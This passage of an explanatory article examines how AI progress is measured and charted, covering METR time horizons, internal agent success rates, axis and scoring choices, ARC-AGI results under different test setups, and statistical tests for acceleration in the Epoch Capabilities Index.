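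Estimates of shorter horizons also change when METR changes its tasks. Between the original version and version 1.1, GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The measured gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore increased from about 26-fold to about 61-fold, although many of the tasks were the same and neither model had changed. METR also changed its testing software, but it attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and to chance. Most of the new values lie within the old intervals, which are wide. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports smaller effects from some statistical choices. For instance, capping the length of tasks at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10–15%.

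In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects to the human times, because METR's testers were few and unrepresentative. If the testers took 50% longer than typical experts on every task, all horizons would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would not change. A percentage error that grew with task length would distort the trend, in either direction. Guesses of how long people need for long tasks may be too high. But if only the best testers finish a long task within the time limit, the average time of the successful attempts will be too low.

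Another common complaint is that 50% is a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that even if Claude Mythos Preview exhausts METR's tasks at 50% success, plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which come from the same fitted curves and are far shorter:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
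| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

By the 50% standard, Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks twice as long as GPT-5.2. By the 80% standard, their time horizons differed by only four minutes, far less than the uncertainty in either figure. Someone deciding which jobs to give a model without checking the results would have seen little change. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates over the longer run, and that it cannot measure a 99% horizon well. It would need many more very short tasks to do so, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

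### Success rates inside OpenAI

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and very few jobs are like that. In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how often their agents succeed at the companies' own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
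| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's curve to these figures gives a rough time horizon for OpenAI's internal work. If each range is represented by its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon more than doubled, from roughly 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. The internal horizon is still several times shorter than the horizon on METR's tasks, where GPT-5.2 had reached 5.9 hours before the period began.

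The same calculation for 80% success is less reliable, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table. It gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Most of the improvement was on long tasks, where agents had usually failed, so the curve became flatter and the point where it crosses 80% hardly moved.

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them, and 25% when they wrote the software that runs finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) lists further rates from the same data, including 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. It also reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have given agents different tasks as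 the models improved. Success rates will rise more slowly than ability if people delegate harder work to better agents, and faster if people learn which tasks suit an agent and stop delegating the others.

### Naam's critique

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses this data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compares the horizons that forecasters expect with OpenAI's figures and similar ones that Google published alongside its model Gemini 4 Argon. For recent models, the forecasters' horizons are converted from the ECI. At 80% success, the converted horizon for comparable models is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the original version of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, exceed those two horizons by factors of 111 and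 114.

The gap is even larger for the strongest model available from any company on 1 September 2026. The conversion gives that model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate of Google's (about nine minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart implies. His explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they choose clear-cut problems and leave out the messy ones that fill a working day.

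The horizons may differ because the two sets of tasks differ. METR had already warned of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, found that agents did worse on the messier ones, and expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It also compares its human times with those of a new employee or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. Someone who knows the code might need 30 minutes for a job that takes a newcomer two hours. That job would count as a two-hour task on METR's scale and a half-hour task on a scale based on the insider's time.

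Naam's article also lists three objections from critics: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would matter most at the 80% level that Naam emphasises. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, perhaps because the request rested on a mistaken idea, an agent would have to complete 59% of the feasible tasks to succeed on half of all tasks, and 94% to succeed on 80%. If a fifth were impossible, even a nearly perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. METR, by contrast, checks its tasks and removes or repairs those with confusing instructions or faulty scoring.

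The size of the gap also depends on the conversion. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues fitted their own conversion to models from 2025 and earlier. The gap looks smaller with horizons that METR measured, since GPT-5.2's 80% horizon of 66 minutes is about five times the rough figure of 13 minutes for OpenAI's work in March. This comparison would understate the gap if OpenAI's staff were using stronger models by then, but it suggests that much of the factor of 133 comes from extending the benchmark trend to models that METR had not tested.

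Naam's central point holds despite these objections. Real assignments do include vague and impossible requests, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an employer can delegate 12-hour jobs to a model. The argument that progress itself is slower than the charts suggest is weaker, because it depends on the 80% standard. On the rough calculation above, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, faster than METR's original figure of seven months.

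METR is extending its own tests towards this kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, covers abilities useful for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

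In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff really do. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on its index.

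## How axes and metrics make progress look vertical or flat

On a chart of the ECI, frontier models' scores rise gradually in a nearly straight line. METR's time horizon looks almost flat on a chart until 2024, then rises almost vertically. The two measures rank models in much the same way, so most of the difference in shape must come from how each chart converts results into vertical position.

### One exponential on two axes

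An exponential curve has no bend of its own, because it grows by the same factor in any two periods of equal length. A chart that ends two years later therefore contains the same curve with every value multiplied by the same number. Plotting software stretches the axis to fit the highest point, which cancels the multiplication, and the new chart looks exactly like the old one. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the heights on a linear axis are always these:

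| Time before the end of the chart | Height on the chart |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 7 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% |
| 3 years | 3% |
| 4 years | 0.9% |

Whatever year the chart ends, everything more than two years earlier lies below about 9% of its height. The elbow in the curve, which looks like the moment when progress took off, moves forward each year, so a reader in 2026 sees it in 2025 where a reader in 2022 would have seen it in 2021.

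The curve also looks steeper when the chart includes more history. About 91% of the rise falls in the last two years, regardless of how many years the chart covers. Those two years take up half the width of a four-year chart, where the curve resembles a ramp, but only a tenth of a 20-year chart, where the same curve resembles a wall.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is a single smooth curve. He is right about true exponentials. The impression that progress is about to become vertical is therefore no evidence of a singularity, because people at every earlier point on the curve could have had the same impression.

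On a logarithmic axis, the exponential becomes a straight line and the elbow disappears. The table places five of METR's estimates on both kinds of axis, with GPT-2 at the bottom of the logarithmic one and Claude Opus 4.6 at the top of both:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 0.005% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 0.5% | 47% |
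| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 8% | 75% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 30% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 100% | 100% |

If the linear chart were ten centimetres high, GPT-2 and GPT-4 would be half a millimetre apart, although GPT-4's horizon was about 100 times as long. On the logarithmic chart, that early progress takes up nearly half the height, but the gain from 3.6 hours to 12 takes up only the top eighth. This could mislead someone who wants to know how many hours of work a model might take over.

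Changes in the growth rate are easier to see on a logarithmic axis. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip switches to a logarithmic chart to show that the horizon seems to rise faster from 2024 onwards. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper on that chart, but on a linear axis it is hard to distinguish from the upward curve of an ordinary exponential.

The choice of scale also affects the curves that researchers fit. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concludes that recent models lie on its nearly straight middle section. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, so a half-hour error counts equally for every model. Predicting 35 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 3.5 would add about as much to the total error as predicting 4.1 hours for GPT-5 instead of 3.6, though the first prediction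 is wrong by a factor of ten and the second by 15%. The longest horizons therefore largely determine the curve, and models from before 2024 have little effect on it. A fit to the logarithm of the horizon would penalise the GPT-4 error far more than the GPT-5 error.

The paper appeared in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons had risen by about 0.6 hours a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and then by about three hours a month from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. This is hard to reconcile with a straight line, but the last estimate is too uncertain to rule one out.

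### Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity"

Some charts use a logarithmic scale for time as well. A famous example is "Countdown to Singularity", from the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to Fortune (2026), the book helped popularise the term "singularity" and predicted that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. The chart plots milestones in biological and technological evolution. Its horizontal axis shows how long before the present each milestone occurred, and its vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points slope down towards the present in nearly a straight line.

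A list of milestones tends to produce such a line even if nobody has measured an acceleration. Suppose that someone picks one milestone for each power of ten:

| Years before the present | Years until the next milestone |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |

Each gap is 90% of the time that remained until the present, so the points form a perfect line. A less regular list would look similar. The next milestone must come before the present, so a gap can never be longer than the time remaining, and no point can lie above the diagonal. A point falls far below it only when two milestones are unusually close together. On axes that cover billions of years, gaps of 50% and 90% of the remaining time appear in almost the same place. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) makes the general complaint that almost anything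 can look like a straight line on a log-log chart.

The line also implies a singularity at the date the chart was drawn. If each gap between milestones is proportional to the time remaining until that date, T, then the number of milestones per year at time t is proportional to 1/(T − t), a hyperbola that becomes infinite at T. A historian in 1500 who chose milestones in the same way would have found a singularity in 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly objected on his blog, The Technium, that on such charts the singularity is always "just about now".

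The chart does show that the listed events cluster towards the present, since evenly spaced milestones would give a horizontal line. But it can't show whether this is because important events have become more frequent or because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones.

The blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line and calculated that major innovations should have been arriving about once a week by September 2005. Kurzweil, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called this "utterly invalid" and argued that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic. That rule permits extending METR's chart, whose horizontal axis is an ordinary calendar. It also makes Kurzweil's own chart much less convincing as a forecast, even though he had titled it a countdown.

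### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The rule for scoring a model's answers can put a bend in a trend even before anyone chooses the axes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

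Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharpness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, the model solves the problem with probability p^10:

| Accuracy per step | All ten steps right |
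|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Between the second and third rows, accuracy per step improves by less than a fifth, but the score increases more than fivefold. In the first row, a model that gets half of all steps right solves about one problem in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a 100-problem test. It would then seem to have no ability until the score rose sharply.

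Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in scores in another way. A model usually gets credit only if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. If one wrong option stays at 40%, raising the correct option from 10% to 39% earns no credit, but a further rise to 41% earns full credit.

To test their explanation, Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, and the sudden rise became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The team also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by scoring them with all-or-nothing metrics.

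The same mechanism affects longer tasks. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) treats a long software task as a chain of short actions that must all succeed, so small differences between models on the short actions become large differences on the whole task.

A jump in a score is less mysterious when an underlying measure improves smoothly, but the jump can still matter. Someone who needs the product of two numbers can't use an answer with one wrong digit, so the exact-match score is the relevant one, and the model goes from useless to useful within a narrow range of per-step accuracy. The smooth measure may give researchers some warning, because they can watch per-step accuracy improve while the final score is still near zero.

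Some jumps survive a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots test results against pre-training loss instead of model size. On several tests, including MMLU, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. The threshold remained when the all-or-nothing score was replaced with continuous ones, such as the probability a model gave to the correct option. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports an abrupt change in loss itself, which is a continuous measure. During a short phase early in training, language models formed internal circuits that continue repeated patterns, and they quickly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

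That second result concerns one model during training, while Wei's team compared models of different sizes, so it does not directly confirm their examples. It does show that a network can acquire a skill suddenly. Schaeffer's argument is therefore a good reason to look for a smoother metric whenever a score leaps, but the leap may still appear on that metric.

### ARC-AGI's long flat line and sudden leap

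The three ARC-AGI tests have produced some of the most abrupt jumps in scores on AI charts. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first test in 2019. Each of its tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per task. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers should help little.

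GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC-AGI test in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize called this a "step-function increase" in capability.

The flat part of this line appears only in the scores of language models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. By late 2024, the best entry on the public leaderboard before o3 had reached 53.6%, according to ARC Prize. o3 would therefore add 22 points on a chart of the best score by any AI system, but 58 points on a chart of OpenAI's own models, where the previous score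 is o1-preview's 18%.

The scoring may also have made early progress look flat, since an answer earns credit only if the whole grid is right. A solver that coloured each of 100 cells correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get the whole grid right in 0.6% of attempts. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the newest language models of early 2026 did poorly on the first test when they answered without extended reasoning, although they had improved on many other tasks. The arrival of reasoning models seems to have been a real change.

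### The leap in log-odds

Plotting a percentage score as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved, can remove its S-curve. The scale runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 50% at zero. Near the top, equal steps represent equal percentage cuts in errors, so 90% to 99% is about as far as 99% to 99.9%. In *More on progress in image recognition*, srconstantin (2017) replotted accuracy on image benchmarks as the negative logarithm of the error rate, which is closely related to log-odds, and several of the curves became nearly straight.

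The table applies the log-odds scale to the first ARC-AGI test:

| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | −2.9 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | −1.5 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | 1.1 |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | 0.1 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 4.2 |

The o3 preview scored 58 percentage points higher than o1-preview, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 23 points higher than the o3 preview. In log-odds, the later gain is larger (3.0 against 2.7), but it took 23 months instead of three. The December gain from o1-preview to the o3 preview is still the steepest part of the series, at about 0.9 log-odds a month, compared with 0.4 a month between GPT-4o and o1-preview.

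The leap disappears if the chart uses the version of o3 that OpenAI released to customers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 53% at medium effort in April, with seven unanswered tasks counted as wrong. From o1-preview to this model, log-odds rose by only 0.2 a month, more slowly than before. The December result came from a version run at almost any price. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model with less computing time available. OpenAI had also trained the December version on 75% of the test's public training tasks, while the public version had no direct training on them.

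Plotting log-odds doesn't show how fast models improved before 2024, because the log-odds of a 0% score are minus infinity, which no chart can display. On a set of 100 tasks, zero correct answers would be compatible with any true success rate up to about 3%. The flat line at the bottom of the percentage chart could therefore represent very different rates of progress. The odds of success less than doubled in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o if GPT-3's true rate was 3%, but grew more than 50-fold if it was 0.1%.

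### The leap in dollars

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost. ARC Prize retroactively priced the o3 preview's 75.7% score at $26 per task and its 87.5% score at $4,560, so the extra 12 points multiplied the cost by about 175. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task, so a chart limited to AI systems cheaper than a human would omit both of these December 2024 records.

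The same chart would show enormous progress in the two years after the leap, when the percentage score was approaching its ceiling. ARC Prize's November 2026 figures, which the newsletter thezvi quotes, put GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% for $0.17 per task and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at 97.5% for $0.06. Sol scored far higher than the o3 preview at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Measured by price, there was at least as much progress in those two years as in the leap itself.

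Some of this progress may reflect practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers trained models on huge numbers of them, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The rising scores and falling costs could therefore be a poor guide to how models handle unfamiliar problems.

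### Two test setups for ARC-AGI-3

The third test, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces static grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, while four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch.

The scoring keeps weak results close to zero. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model used, then squares the result:

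| Model's actions compared with a person's | Score without squaring | Actual score for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as many | 20% | 4% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |

Steady improvement in efficiency therefore produces a curve that starts flat and ends steep. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human, and gives later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, a model that plays the first one perfectly and fails the rest earns one fifteenth of the points. These rules prevent models from scoring well by trying actions at random, but they also make early progress on the chart look smaller.

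However, squaring probably explains little of the later leap. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The main change was that models could work out more games, which would produce a steep rise with or without squaring.

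The test setup mattered more. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. The model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also needed about a sixth as much output.

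ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. The standard one gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. On the semi-private games, which outsiders can't see, the results are:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
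| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

A chart of the highest published scores rises from 7.8% to 99.9% in two months. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this widely repeated comparison mixes scores from two setups, and says TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists the two figures in one column. In the standard setup alone, the highest score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

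The two setups also show different progress over the following months. With the adapter, the line is flat because scores can't rise above 100%. In the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra gained nearly eight points to reach 70.3%, and could gain another 30. Its 100% score with the adapter also cost less, at $4,100 compared with $24,200 in the standard setup.

ARC Prize says the standard setup compares companies more fairly, and thinks a truly general AI should be able to pass with it. OpenAI prefers settings that match its products. Someone deciding what to use a model for should probably look at the adapter score, because it reflects how the model normally runs. For measuring a trend, using the same setup throughout matters more than which setup is used.

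### Whether any axis measures capability

Log-odds, dollars and time horizons all have exact definitions, but Lewis argues that none of them measures capability. Saying that progress has sped up, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement. Benchmark scores can rank models, but they don't provide such a scale.

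A clear bend in a trend is weak evidence of acceleration if the scale has no fixed units, because rescaling can change the trend's shape without changing the order of the models, as with the ECI. For any series of scores that only rises, someone could stretch some parts of the vertical axis and compress others until the points lay on a straight line. The data do little to show whether the ECI's own spacing is right. Lewis notes that the formula fitted the scores about equally well when Epoch AI replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%.

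The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shows how much depends on the unit:

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 3.6 hours | 61-fold |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126 | 150 | 24 points |
| Odds of success on a benchmark with a steepness of 1 | | | 2.9-fold |
| A test of ten cognitive domains | 27% | 57% | 2.1-fold |

The measures also disagree on whether the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people found the step to GPT-5 less impressive, but it was about twice as large on Ho and colleagues' original index and about 30 times as large on Lewis's reading of the time horizons.

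The last row of the table comes from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI and economic growth. The paper concludes from METR's seven-month doubling time that AI systems will be "over 1000 times as capable" within six years. The arithmetic is correct, because six years contain a little over ten doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 1,250. The paper also projects that AI in 2030 will be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 25 times as capable as GPT-4. On the ten-domain test, the paper's other measure, GPT-5 is about twice as capable as GPT-4.

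O'Neill and colleagues do warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. But even if it did, the conclusion would also assume that capability is proportional to the length of a task. By the estimates Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, three months later, had one of 719. On that assumption, the gain of 426 minutes would be a greater advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this example may be unfair, since the estimates are so uncertain and the 80% horizons give a smaller gap. Still, whenever a quantity more than doubles from one model to the next, the latest gain is larger than the previous total.

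Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from the human timings, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for that person. A mathematician may solve in an hour what would take a beginner weeks of study, yet few people would call the mathematician hundreds of times more capable. If difficulty works this way, steady gains in ability will appear as exponential growth in the time horizon. METR's results fit this idea, since each additional 6% of its tasks that a model completes corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. A chart of the share of tasks completed therefore looks much like the horizon chart on a logarithmic axis.

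*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also argues against reading meaning into the slopes and jumps of ordinary benchmark scores, but it makes an exception for time horizons because they estimate a real quantity. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. Lewis accepts this as a reasonable starting point but doubts that time horizons track economic value closely. As horizons rose from around one hour to five, the effect of AI tools on software developers in METR's studies ranged from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%.

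A thousandfold longer horizon would therefore be a definite and remarkable result about task length, but calling the system "a thousand times as capable" would add nothing measurable. Lewis recommends replacing questions about AI in general with narrower ones that have their own units, such as the number of security incidents or the price customers will pay for a better model, and considers economic measures the least bad summary. Those measures also differ, since AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially while any effect on employment has been hard to detect.

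## Whether the trend jumped or steepened after 2019

Whether a trend shows a break depends on the scale used to measure capability, and testing for one requires scores for many models on the same scale. Most tests therefore use the ECI or the logarithm of METR's time horizon, both of which show steady progress as a straight line. Epoch AI re-estimates the ECI as new results arrive, and the scores below come from its 1 September 2026 version unless another date is given.

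### The change of slope in 2024

In December 2025 Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a new record on the index since December 2021. It fitted one straight line to their scores, and then two that had to meet at a breakpoint. It tested 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

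Two lines can always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit, with a break in the trend, scored better on both. It also did better in about 90% of random resamplings of the data on one score and 80% on the other. But with only 17 data points, the size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. The 90% interval for its size runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

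A similar test by Ho and colleagues also put the break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterward. But in the team's earlier trials on artificial data in which progress never accelerated, the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. A break found this way is therefore a reason to look for other evidence. As further evidence, the same paper reports that a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the index's trend would have slightly underestimated the next year's models.

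METR's time horizons point the same way, but the size of the change depends on the tasks. METR calculated these doubling times in January 2026:

| Models released from | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so both figures in the first row use the same early estimates. The interval for models since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days with the original tasks but not with the new ones, so the original data alone don't establish an acceleration. The two estimates since 2024 differ little in days, but one implies that horizons grow about tenfold a year and the other about 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

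### Testing curves on unseen data

A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. On the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main measure was the typical prediction error over the following six months.

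The report compared eight curves:

- a straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allow both a jump and a change of slope
- a line with at most one break, at a date chosen by a program
- four curves that bend upward to different degrees: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential
- a hyperbola

It applied them to four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. The separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the first three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the results are clearer evidence of an acceleration than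 of the shape of the growth.

The results held up when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One of these spread each gain evenly over the days between releases, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. However, the separate lines had an advantage because their fit used information about which models were reasoning models, while most of the other curves used only dates.

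On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests developers have not trained them for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

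Epoch AI updated the ECI trends in September 2026. It reports that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The scores behind those averages show when the pace changed:

| From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
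| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 11.1 | 11 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 15 |

The pace rose once, in 2024, and then stayed roughly constant for 21 months, as the matching rates in the last two rows show.

The first two rows complicate the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models made almost no progress on the index in the year after GPT-4, then gained 11 points the year after that. Their average of 6 is low mainly because the line starts at GPT-4, which was unusually strong for its date. GPT-4's score is also uncertain (the interval is 121 to 130), and a lower true score would mean faster progress in that first year. Still, non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up in 2024, which reasoning alone can't explain.

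The update also helps explain why the December test put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. That test required its two lines to meet, so it could not represent a jump. Epoch AI's September lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A method that allows only a change of slope will therefore tend to put the break before the jump.

No model in the September data had passed Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5. The trend predicts that a record-setting model released in early December 2026 would score about 169, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175. A result outside that range would be evidence of another change.

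### The size of the jumps from GPT-3 to o1

A jump can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, but for GPT-3 there is hardly any earlier rate to use. Epoch AI lists METR's original time horizons as 0.04 minutes for GPT-2 and 0.15 minutes for GPT-3, an increase of 1.9 doublings. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, that is about one year of progress. OpenAI announced GPT-2 15 months before GPT-3 but released the full-sized version only seven months before, so GPT-3 was between three months behind the trend and half a year ahead of it. Even this range is too narrow, because the estimate for GPT-2 is so uncertain.

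GPT-4 looks more like a jump. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, which METR's trend dates to March 2022, the horizon doubled about every 288 days. It then rose from 0.6 minutes to 5.4 minutes in one year, or 3.2 doublings. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken two and a half years, so GPT-4 arrived about a year and a half early. METR's revised horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 reduces that lead to one year.

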